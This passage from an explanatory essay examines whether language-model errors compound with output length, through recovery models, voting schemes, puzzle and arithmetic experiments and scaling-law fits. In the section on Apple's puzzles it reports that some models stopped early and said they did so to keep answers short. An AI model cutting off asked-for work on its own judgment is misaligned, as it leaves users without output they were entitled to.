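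LeCun doesn't need to assume a single acceptable path, because he defines e as the chance of leaving the whole set of correct answers. Estimating e by comparing a model's output with a reference text does require that assumption. A model with a loss of 3 typically gives only about 5% probability to the token the author actually used, but that doesn't mean it is wrong 95% of the time, since "big" would often have done as well as "large".

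### A model that can recover

Miranda proposes a rival to LeCun's formula with two states, on track and off track. At each step, a model that is on track has a probability a of going off, and a model that is off track has a probability b of getting back. Over a long run, departures and returns must balance. If π is the share of steps that the model spends on track, then

π·a = (1 − π)·b, so π = b / (a + b).

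With a = 1% and b = 20%, π is 0.2/0.21, or about 95%. A model that starts on track has a chance of 0.952 + 0.048 × 0.79ᵗ of being on track after t steps. By step 10 this is within half a percentage point of the long-run value, so further steps make almost no difference. Even if b were 1%, the model would be on track half the time in the long run.

Being able to recover from mistakes doesn't raise the chance of a run without any. In a thousand steps, this model goes off track nine or ten times on average, and the chance that it never does is 0.004%. How much these mistakes matter depends on the task. A mathematician can make many false starts and still reach a correct proof, but someone who sends a payment to the wrong account may never get it back.

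If one error in a hundred is permanent, exponential decay returns, but it is much slower. Half of all runs reach about step 7,300 without a permanent error, compared with step 69 if every error is permanent. For long runs, the error rate in LeCun's formula should therefore be the rate of errors that are never repaired.

Miranda doesn't fit the two-state model to any measurements, so the 20% is only an illustration. But models clearly do recover from errors, as when one writes a wrong answer in its chain of thought and then corrects it. In such cases, the chance of a correct final answer rises as the text gets longer, which can't happen under LeCun's formula.

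### Whether a few tokens carry the risk

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose a different repair. They think that most of the risk lies in a small number of "key tokens", such as factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic. The other tokens mostly follow from grammar and from what the text has already established. If k of the n tokens are key, then

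P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k),

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non, the rate on the others, approaches zero as context accumulates.

Everything now depends on how fast k grows. Take an error rate of 1% on key tokens and zero on the rest:

- If k is the square root of n, a text of 10,000 tokens has 100 key tokens and a 37% chance of being correct. At a million tokens the chance is down to 0.004%.
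- If k grows as the logarithm of n, success follows a power law. With 69 key tokens in a thousand and 138 in a million, for instance, the chance falls from 50% to 25%.
- If k never exceeds 100, the chance never falls below 37%, however long the text.

Arbuzov and colleagues find it plausible that the number of key tokens, k, grows slowly with output length, n, because even a book-length argument involves a limited number of critical decisions. Their main measurement comes from Fang and colleagues, who found that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. This doesn't support slow growth, because if 9% of tokens are key at every length, k is proportional to n and the decay is still exponential.

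Concentrating errors in fewer tokens doesn't help if the average error rate stays the same. If that rate is 1% and all the errors fall on 9% of the tokens, each of those tokens has an error rate of about 11%. The chance of getting a thousand-token text right is then 0.0025%, slightly worse than LeCun's 0.004%.

So the proposal works only if k grows more slowly than the text. That might be true of a long report that elaborates a few conclusions, but it is unlikely for a long multiplication, where every digit must be right. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

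### Repeating each step

Someone stuck with an unreliable model can also run every step several times and take the majority answer. With three independent tries, the majority is wrong if exactly two tries are wrong or if all three are:

3e²(1 − e) + e³.

This overstates the error, because it assumes that all wrong tries agree with one another. For e = 1% the result is about 0.03%, so tripling the work raises the length at which the odds of success are even from 69 steps to about 2,300.

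More tries reduce the error very quickly. A majority of r tries can fail only if at least half of them are wrong. Any particular pattern of right and wrong tries in which that happens has a probability of at most (e(1 − e))^(r/2). There are no more than 2ʳ patterns, so the chance of a wrong majority is at most

(2√(e(1 − e)))ʳ.

For e = 1%, the expression in the outer brackets is about 0.2, so each extra try divides the bound by about five. Over n steps, the total chance of failure is at most n × 0.2ʳ. An r of about log(n/δ)/log 5 keeps this below a fixed level δ, and that value grows only as the logarithm of n. By exact calculation rather than the bound, keeping the total chance of failure below 2% takes five tries per step for a thousand steps, nine for a million and 13 for a billion.

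Majority voting has to happen after each step. A thousand-step run with a 1% error rate per step is almost never right from start to finish, so a majority vote among complete runs would almost never give a correct result either.

The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to know how a brain or a computer could work reliably when its parts did not. He gave his answer in lectures in 1952 and published it in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. His problem was harder than the one above, because the parts that counted the votes could fail too. Let x be the chance that each of a voter's three inputs is wrong, and v the chance that the voter reports the opposite of the majority. Its output is then wrong with probability

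v + (1 − 2v)(3x² − 2x³).

In a network with many layers, each voter can take its inputs from three voters in the layer before. If v is 1%, the error rate of the outputs settles at about 1.03%, however many layers are added. In a plain chain of parts that each flip the signal 1% of the time, the error rate would drift towards 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. This kind of voting fails if v is above one sixth. Below that threshold, von Neumann could carry each signal on a bundle of wires, and adding wires reduced the chance that most of them were wrong.

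His calculation also required the inputs to fail independently, so he had the wires in each bundle shuffled at random between layers. Nobody can do the equivalent for a language model's mistakes. Three tries by the same model share its weights, the gaps in its training data and any misleading prompt. Suppose that a tenth of the 1% error comes from mistakes that every try repeats. No number of votes can then reduce the error below 0.1% per step, so the chance of finishing without an error is no better than even at 693 steps and keeps falling exponentially after that.

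How much voting helps therefore depends on the type of mistake. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an experiment in which taking the most common answer from several sampled chains of thought raised a model's score on a set of grade-school maths problems by 17.9 percentage points. Slips in reasoning differ from one try to the next, so voting can correct them. But if the model has a fact wrong, it tends to get it wrong every time, and voting confirms the mistake. Arbuzov and colleagues have no method for predicting which kind of mistake a task will produce. In tests on a simple repetitive task, Sinha and colleagues found that voting over parallel outputs didn't match the gains from using a larger model.

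### The best case for LeCun's view

A better argument for LeCun's conclusion is that errors are not independent, because each mistake makes the next one more likely. In pretraining, a model always continues text that people wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. After a mistake, that text may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model would have no examples of how to continue it.

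Roboticists know the problem from machines that learn by imitation. A self-driving car trained only on good driving has no examples of steering back from the edge of the road. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that if such a learner has an error rate of e per step, its mistakes over n steps can grow in proportion to e·n² instead of e·n. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, an average of one step is wrong if each mistake is isolated, but about 37 are wrong if the first mistake ruins every later step.

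On the podcast, Lex Fridman asked whether the training text might pull a model back towards the truth, since it presumably contains a lot of truth. LeCun said no, because training can cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. Developers can fine-tune a model for perhaps 80% of what people ask, but a string of random characters, or a few words swapped into another language, may still produce nonsense. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he adds that fine-tuning gets ridiculously expensive as the range of questions widens. These are reasonable worries about unfamiliar questions, but they apply to one-word answers as much as to long ones, so they don't support an exponential in n.

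The argument about leaving the training distribution does concern length, but one weakness is that unfamiliar text needn't be wrong. If a model's word choices differ even slightly from those of human writers, a long passage by the model becomes extremely improbable as human writing. The same is true of a person with a slightly odd style, who may still make no errors.

The argument is also weak because models no longer learn only by imitation. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on its own output, including its mistakes, and is rewarded if it still reaches a good result, which is roughly the training the car lacked. Sinha and colleagues found that models became more error-prone after seeing their own earlier mistakes, and that making the models larger didn't fix this. Models that reason at length before answering didn't have the problem. The drift LeCun's defenders describe is therefore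 real, but not all autoregressive models have it.

LeCun's exception for a "major redesign" could cover some newer systems. He told Manyika that systems are "no longer pure LLMs" if they generate many candidate texts and use a separate network to pick the best. On the podcast he had called this kind of search incredibly wasteful. That objection is about the computation required, and it is much weaker than "doomed". A reasoning model that corrects itself in its own chain of thought is harder for him to exclude, because it needs no separate network and still writes one token after another.

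Errors can also compound in LeCun's preferred alternative. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) describes a system that plans by predicting the consequences of its actions, with each prediction based on the last. His answer to this build-up of errors is to plan hierarchically. To get from New York to Paris, the top level plans a taxi to the airport and a flight, and leaves the individual movements to lower levels. This reduces n in the formula. A language model can benefit in the same way by writing an outline before filling in the sections.

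The Brown slides don't include the formula. In them, LeCun grants that AI can write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad, and asks why it still can't clear a dinner table. He now argues that predicting tokens doesn't work for continuous, noisy data such as video. He made a similar case in Seoul in October 2026. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report, he said that predicting the next word does very well in programming and mathematics because they involve predictable sequences. But programs and proofs are where the (1 − e)ⁿ argument should apply most strongly, since one wrong line can ruin the whole thing. He may be right about video and robots, but that argument is about the kind of data a model learns from and doesn't depend on the length of the output.

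## Experiments that make a simple task longer

The simplest way to test whether small errors compound is to take a task whose steps are all easy and keep adding steps. Researchers have done this with multiplication, puzzles and sums since 2023. Success nearly always falls as the task gets longer, but it seldom follows the curve (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the error rate per step and n is the number of steps. Some changes of method have also greatly increased the length at which models fail.

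### Multiplying large numbers

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplying numbers of up to five digits, on logic puzzles, and on a problem about choosing numbers from a list. ChatGPT got 55% of the three-digit by three-digit products right and GPT-4 got 59%, but accuracy was close to zero on the largest problems.

The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect at the sizes it had been trained on but still failed at larger ones. Training it on examples that spelled out the schoolbook method step by step gave the same result. The researchers also spent $90,000 training it for far longer than seemed useful, hoping that a general rule would emerge as it had in some smaller experiments, but the result did not change.

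When the models wrote out their working, the early steps were almost always right, and later steps were wrong increasingly often. Wrong results came more often from a correct operation on an earlier wrong number than from a new mistake, as one would expect if errors compound. But the models probably weren't following the method. In four-digit by two-digit products, a size missing from the training data, 82.3% of the correct final answers had at least one mistake in their working. Dziri and colleagues think the models had memorised some products and matched patterns for the rest, such as getting the last digit of the answer from the last digits of the two numbers.

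The paper also contains a theorem about tasks in which each step uses the result of the one before. Suppose a step goes wrong with probability ε, and a wrong result comes right again with probability at most c. After many steps, the chance of being right can be no higher than about

c / (c + ε).

This is Miranda's formula for a model that can recover, with different letters. The "exponential" in the theorem describes how fast the chance of success approaches this ceiling, which can be high; in the earlier example it was 95%. Dziri and colleagues get almost certain failure by assuming that c is much smaller than ε, because the only recoveries they consider are those in which a wrong number happens to lead to the right result. A model that rereads its working and fixes mistakes can have a much larger c. The theorem doesn't depend on anything about transformers, so it applies equally to a person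 who never checks their work.

Later training methods did much better on the same task. In 2024 Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi (who also worked on *Faith and Fate*) and Stuart Shieber taught the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, to multiply with written working, then gradually removed the working from the training examples. The model could then multiply two nine-digit numbers without written steps, with up to 99% accuracy. With ordinary training it couldn't get past four digits by four. In Deng's informal tests of commercial models, GPT-4o did poorly beyond four by four, the reasoning model o1 managed up to about nine by nine, and o3-mini, in early 2025, did poorly beyond 13 by 13.

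So transformers were never limited to three-digit multiplication. But the small GPT-2 was trained on problems of the same size as those it was tested on, so its result doesn't refute the finding that skill at small products doesn't carry over to larger ones by itself.

### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, set off a much louder argument in June 2025. It tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made any size. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In the other puzzles, the player swaps two rows of checkers,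 rearranges stacks of blocks, or gets actors and their agents across a river in a small boat.

The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from early 2025. Each model tried every puzzle size 25 times. On small puzzles, the versions of Claude and DeepSeek without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning versions or better. On medium puzzles, reasoning helped. Beyond some size every model scored zero, and on the Tower of Hanoi the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near that point they wrote less reasoning than on easier puzzles, although most were well below their length limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference.

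This drop is too sudden for a constant error rate per move to explain. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. A model that solved it 95% of the time and kept the same error rate per move would solve eight disks about 66% of the time. Claude's first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40 of 255. It also went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, though with ten it got past move 100.

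The number of moves is also a poor guide to difficulty. The same model that made a hundred correct moves in the disk puzzle made only about four in the river puzzle, where three pairs need just 11 crossings. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few river puzzles with three or more pairs because these are rare on the web.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) found that Apple had mistakenly counted every attempt at unsolvable versions of the river puzzle as a failure. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from a later version of their paper, but noted that most models had already failed at the puzzle with three pairs, which is solvable.

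Lawsen also blamed limits on output length. At about ten tokens per move, the 64,000 tokens that Apple allowed can hold the moves for 12 disks but not for 13. Some models stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer from getting too long. Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the real limit, and suggested that the models misjudged how much room they had. This may explain some unfinished answers, but it doesn't explain an illegal move 40 moves in. The random choice of tokens didn't cause the collapse either. When Shojaee and colleagues made R1 always pick its most probable token, it collapsed at eight disks, one disk earlier than before.

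Finally, Lawsen asked for a program instead of a list of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always wrote a short program that correctly solved the puzzle for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the standard program is probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test reasoning without tools. That is a fair aim, but it means the Apple experiment measured only whether a model can carry out hundreds of steps in its own text. A system that can write and run a ten-line program can easily solve the Tower of Hanoi.

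Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran two of the puzzles later in 2025. On the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they had to give only a few moves at a time. On solvable versions of the river puzzle, they succeeded with more than 100 pairs, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the solution is so repetitive. With more than five pairs, the puzzle is solvable only if the boat holds at least four people, and one pair can then ferry the others across one pair at a time. For 100 pairs, this takes about 200 crossings, nearly all of which repeat the same steps.

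### Keeping a running total

The models in Apple's experiment followed the right plan for many moves before going wrong, so Sinha and colleagues suspected that the errors came from carrying out the plan rather than finding it. To test this, they built a task that needs no planning or knowledge. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total.

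The first tests used two families of open models, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion), without letting them reason in writing. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15, an average error rate of about 4.5% per turn. Larger models lasted for more turns, with no sign that the gains were shrinking, although three or four sizes per family are too few to fit a trend. The task required no outside knowledge, so the common explanation that larger models do better because they know more does not apply here.

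The error rate rose during each run. Two possible causes were the growing length of the conversation and the buildup of the model's own mistakes in it. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones, or with a chosen share of wrong ones, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With only correct answers in the history, models were still somewhat less accurate than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, lost almost no accuracy from length alone, but wrong answers in the history still made them less accurate.

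A likely reason is that pretraining rewards a model for continuing a text in the most plausible way, and the most plausible continuation of a list full of errors is another error. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to produce the right answer instead of the likely one. Removing the reasoning from earlier turns may also have helped, because the models then worked out each turn afresh. Hiding all but the latest few turns from a model without reasoning helped too. Telling models to recheck their totals did not reliably help. The Gemma models improved at first but then ran out of context, and the Qwen models made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

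In another test, the model received all the words at once and had to give only the final sum. Even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers without writing out their working. The leading models of mid-2025 could add many more when they did write it out. The second column gives the longest sum that each got right at least 80% of the time. The third gives the error rate per step this implies if errors are independent and equally likely at every step.

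| Model | Numbers added | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet differ in accuracy by only about 0.04 percentage points per addition, but one can manage sums five times as long as the other can.

A list of numbers can be added in any order, so a model might find a shortcut that other long tasks don't offer. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, where the order matters, and saw the same pattern. Models that answered directly couldn't multiply even two small matrices, but models that reasoned in writing handled much longer chains.

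They also read other researchers' notes on failed runs by AI agents. They estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, looked like an agent repeating or building on its own mistakes. This estimate is based on their judgement of the notes rather than an experiment. Mistakes are also harder to define in real tasks, because there is usually more than one right path.

### A million moves without an error

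If a model's own history is part of the problem, one remedy is to withhold that history. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this with the Tower of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and got every move right.

The model was GPT-4.1 mini, which is small and cheap and doesn't reason at length. It made an error roughly once in a thousand moves on this task. With no way to correct errors, its chance of completing a million moves would have been about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶.

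Each move was a separate call to the model. The prompt gave the rules, the position of the disks, the previous move and a simple strategy:

- If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise.
- Otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve it.

The model replied with a move and the resulting position, and a program put that position into the next prompt.

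For every move, the program kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong answer, the right one wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If p is 99.9%, a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error, and a lead of three would give a 99.9% chance. The required lead grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps, as with the majority votes described earlier.

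If each call produced m moves instead of one, two calls would agree only when both got the whole batch right or made exactly the same mistakes. According to Meyerson and colleagues, this would multiply the cost by 1/pᵐ⁻¹, where p is the chance of getting a single move right. At p = 0.999, the cost would be 2.7 times as high for batches of 1,000 moves and about 22,000 times as high for batches of 10,000.

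The program also threw away any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Very long replies were wrong about 10% of the time, usually because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. More importantly, when the bad replies were kept, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than they would have been if errors were independent. One move still took 18 votes before the right answer won. In several replies, the model had read a stack of disks from the wrong end, taken disk 14 to be on top instead of disk 2, and chosen the same illegal move.

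With at least three votes per move, the run took more than three million calls to the model. The shortest reply was 256 tokens, so the model wrote at least 800 million tokens in total. At OpenAI's list price of $1.60 per million, those tokens would cost at least $1,300 or so, not counting the prompts. An ordinary program prints the same list of moves in about a second. Meyerson and colleagues know this, and used the puzzle because they could check every move.

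For this task, the experiment refutes the claim that a long chain of model outputs must go wrong, and it does so at a price a small company can pay. The result does not cover a single model writing one continuous answer, or tasks without a ready-made plan. People supplied the strategy here, and it is unusually convenient because every step is tiny and has one right answer, and the next step needs only a few lines of information.

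In a smaller experiment, again on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues had the agents split up the problem themselves. The system used GPT-4.1 mini throughout and solved all the five-digit by five-digit products and 95% of the six-digit ones. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can break into small enough steps.

### Moves that a model gets wrong every time

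Voting also works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that this condition fails on Apple's checkers puzzle, in which n red and n blue pieces swap sides on a strip with one empty square, in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Again the prompt supplied the strategy, and each move was a separate call. The models included OpenAI's o4-mini, from April 2025, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, both set to low reasoning.

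On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini got no move wrong more than 8% of the time. On the checkers puzzle, most moves had almost no errors, but a few positions went wrong more than half the time. For o4-mini, this began with 12 pieces a side, which takes 168 moves. Taking more votes at such a position makes the right answer less likely to win. If the right answer has a 45% chance of getting each vote and a single wrong answer has the other 55%, the right answer is first to a three-vote lead 35% of the time, but first to a ten-vote lead only 12% of the time.

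When a model made a mistake, it had usually picked the right move but copied out the new position wrongly. In a long row of identical red pieces, o4-mini would leave one out, and GPT-5.2 would add an extra blue one. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the pieces might prevent these errors, but they didn't test it.

Their remedy was to let the model look ahead. If several replies about the next move agree, the program accepts it. If they disagree, the model predicts the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and the program uses those longer predictions as votes on the disputed move. Changing the starting point can help a lot. In its hardest position with 15 pieces a side, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started there and every time when it started two moves earlier.

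With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 pieces a side, a size at which isolated moves had failed. GPT-5.2 solved 80% with 17 a side, which takes 323 moves. The models Apple tested had collapsed on the same puzzle at four a side, or 24 moves, but they had to write the whole solution in one answer. Much of the gain may therefore come from the method rather than the newer models. The method also used many tokens. A 195-move solution by o4-mini took about seven million, compared with 1.5 million with plain voting, and a 323-move solution by GPT-5.2 took over 43 million.

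This limits the voting remedy, because one bad position can stop every run even when the average error rate, which the usual calculations start from, is tiny. However, different models had trouble with largely different positions, so asking two models might be a cheaper solution than asking one model for eight moves at a time.

### Long calculations on open models

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on plain arithmetic. In each problem, the model starts with two numbers, follows a list of instructions such as "add the last two results", and gives the final value. Average accuracy fell from 63% with five steps to 20% with 95. Accuracy was 24 percentage points lower when a step could use results from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent ones.

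Twelve of the 15 models have 30 billion parameters or fewer, and none is a commercial frontier model. But gpt-oss-120b and Kimi-K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, both lost more than 55 points between the shortest and longest problems, so size alone doesn't explain the result.

This decline is still much slower than LeCun's formula predicts. A constant error rate that gives 63% accuracy at five steps would give 0.015% at 95 steps, rather than the observed 20%. The average covers strong and weak models on easy and hard operations, and the easy combinations keep succeeding at lengths where the hard ones fail.

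The longer problems were also harder in ways other than length. Models did about 35 points better on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Repeated multiplication produced numbers above 10¹⁹⁰, so later steps involved far more digits than early ones. The answer key came from ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps only about 16 digits when the inputs are decimals, so the scoring could mark an exact answer wrong. Models also failed to give a readable answer about 25 points more often on the longest problems than on the shortest, which accounts for part of the fall.

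Panda and colleagues report that models rarely recovered after a wrong first answer. Counting a problem as solved if any answer in the output was right, instead of only the first, raised accuracy by just 0.03 percentage points. But this measures only corrections made after a model has stated a final answer. A reasoning model makes most of its corrections before that, and the figure doesn't include those.

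*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) offers weaker evidence. Li gave 500 grade-school maths problems to GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat, then asked each model to check the solutions it had got wrong. GPT-3.5 fixed 27% of its errors, Claude 29%, and DeepSeek, the most accurate of the three, 17%. Li concludes that stronger models make deeper mistakes, which are harder to repair. But DeepSeek made only 30 errors and fixed five, so the difference could easily be chance.

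With up to three rounds of checking, GPT-3.5 fixed 68% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku fixed 61%. Li ran these checks only on wrong solutions, so the figures don't measure how often another round would have turned a right answer into a wrong one. Li also didn't vary the length of the problems. GPT-3.5 dates from 2023 and Claude 3 Haiku from early 2024, and none of the three models reasons at length before answering.

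## How prediction error falls as models grow

In Sinha and colleagues' running-total test, larger models went longer before making a mistake. How far scaling can reduce errors therefore matters for long tasks, and critics have also based separate arguments about the limits of scaling on this question. Researchers have studied it most closely by measuring the loss, a measure of prediction error. Before those measurements existed, there were two theoretical reasons to expect large neural networks to learn badly.

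### What older theory predicted

In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman coined the term "curse of dimensionality" for the way problems rapidly become harder as the number of variables grows. Suppose a system has to learn a function of d measurements and can rely only on similar inputs having similar outputs. Its examples must then cover the whole range of inputs. Ten examples along each measurement means 10 for one measurement, 100 for two and 10ᵈ for d. To halve the error, the system needs examples spaced half as far apart, which multiplies their number by 2ᵈ. A 16-by-16-pixel picture has 256 measurements, so each halving would take about 10⁷⁷ times as many examples. In 1982 the statistician Charles Stone proved that no method can avoid this kind of growth if it can assume only that the function is smooth.

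In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues trained a network on about 7,300 256-pixel images of handwritten digits, and it misread only about 5% of new ones. This doesn't contradict Stone's theorem, because handwriting has much more structure than the theorem assumes. Nearly all possible arrangements of 256 pixels look like static, and a network that reads digits doesn't have to learn about them.

Statisticians also worried about overfitting. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through any ten points, measurement errors included, and swing wildly between them, so the usual advice was to keep a model small relative to its data. In *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992), Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat concluded that the networks of the time were largely inadequate for hard problems in perception, regardless of hardware. They argued that a network flexible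 enough to learn such a task from scratch would need an impractical number of examples.

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found in 2016 that a network with enough capacity to overfit can still predict well on new examples. Their image network memorised random labels for all its training pictures, yet when they trained it on the true labels, it classified most new pictures correctly. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues later found that error on new examples often rises until a model is just large enough to fit its training data, then falls again as the model grows further. Pretraining also leaves less room for overfitting, because a language model trains on most of its text only once, and memorising one passage does little to lower the loss on the next.

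### Measuring the curve

Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu published the first broad set of measurements in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger datasets. In each field, error fell as a power law in the amount of data. Existing theory mostly gave exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the measured ones were usually between 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the error takes four times the data with an exponent of 0.5, about seven times with 0.35, and about 20,000 times with 0.07. Better network designs lowered the error at every data size but didn't seem to change the exponent.

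So the old theory was too pessimistic about whether large networks would learn and too optimistic about how quickly more data would help.

Kaplan and colleagues did the same for language models in 2020. The network's depth and width mattered little if its total size stayed the same. Larger models also needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss, whereas the worry about overfitting would suggest they needed more. Kaplan and colleagues therefore advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model about five times as large on less than twice as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from the same year, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

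The 2020 paper also forecasts where progress might stop. Its formula for compute eventually gives a lower loss than its formula for data allows, because its recommended training recipe uses so little text. The two curves cross at roughly a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 9 × 10²³ operations, at a loss of about 1.7. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that transformers might reach their best possible performance near this point, though they warned that the figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. The usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute is more than 20 times the compute at the crossing point.

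The crossing point depended on how compute was split between model size and training text. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. They found that model size and training text should grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as DeepMind had used for its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher and did better on nearly every test.

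Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the earlier advice on how Kaplan's team adjusted the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to other details, such as whether the count of operations included the network's last layer. Because the exponent depends on these details, it is an unreliable basis for predictions many orders of magnitude beyond the data.

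### Working through the Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in one formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ,

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third is the penalty for having finite text.

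For Chinchilla, N is 70 billion, and N to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, so the second term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. D is 1.4 trillion, and D to the power 0.28 is about 2,520, so the third term is 0.163. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a total of about 1.94.

Multiplying both N and D by ten raises compute a hundredfold. The second term falls to 0.038 and the third to 0.086, for a total loss of about 1.81. The part of the loss above the floor halves, from 0.247 to 0.124. Repeating this step gives the rest of this table. The last column shows the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token.

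| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Loss | Loss above the floor | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.937 | 0.247 | 14.4% |
| 100 | 1.814 | 0.124 | 16.3% |
| 10,000 | 1.752 | 0.062 | 17.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.722 | 0.032 | 17.9% |
| No limit | 1.690 | 0 | 18.5% |

The same formula supports both people who say there is no wall and people who see steeply diminishing returns. Multiplying compute by 100 halves the reducible loss from any starting point, as the third column shows. The gains also shrink each time. In the second column, the first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.123, the next by 0.061 and the one after that by 0.031.

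Small differences in loss also matter more than they seem to, because they add up over a text. Over a thousand tokens, the model in the second row assigns the actual text a probability about 10⁵³ times as high as Chinchilla does.

Ord's estimate that each halving of the error takes a million times as much compute comes from Kaplan's formula for compute, which has no floor. With a floor of 1.69, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, because half of that is 0.97, which is below the floor. Halving only the part of the loss above the floor takes about a hundred times as much compute. The compute needed to halve "the error" therefore depends on whether the error includes the part that no model could remove.

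The formula also shows why model size and training text should grow together. If DeepMind had kept Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens and made the model infinitely large, the predicted loss would have fallen only to 1.85. Ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text would have lowered it to 1.81.

Hoffmann's published constants were wrong. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, read the results off one of Hoffmann's charts and fitted the formula again in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. The original constants fitted the points poorly, and their margins of error were so narrow that justifying them would have taken more than 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team traced the problem to a fitting program that had stopped too early. The corrected formula agrees better than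 the original with the advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter.

With the new constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97, and ten times the parameters and text gives 1.89. Halving the reducible part of the loss takes about 50 times the compute instead of 100. The floor, E, changed much more. It is now 1.82, slightly higher than the 1.81 that the original formula gave for the larger model, so under the new formula no model of any size could reach that loss. E changed this much without any new data because estimating it means extending the curve far past the largest run, and a claim about the best possible model shouldn't rest on it.

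### Why the exponent is small

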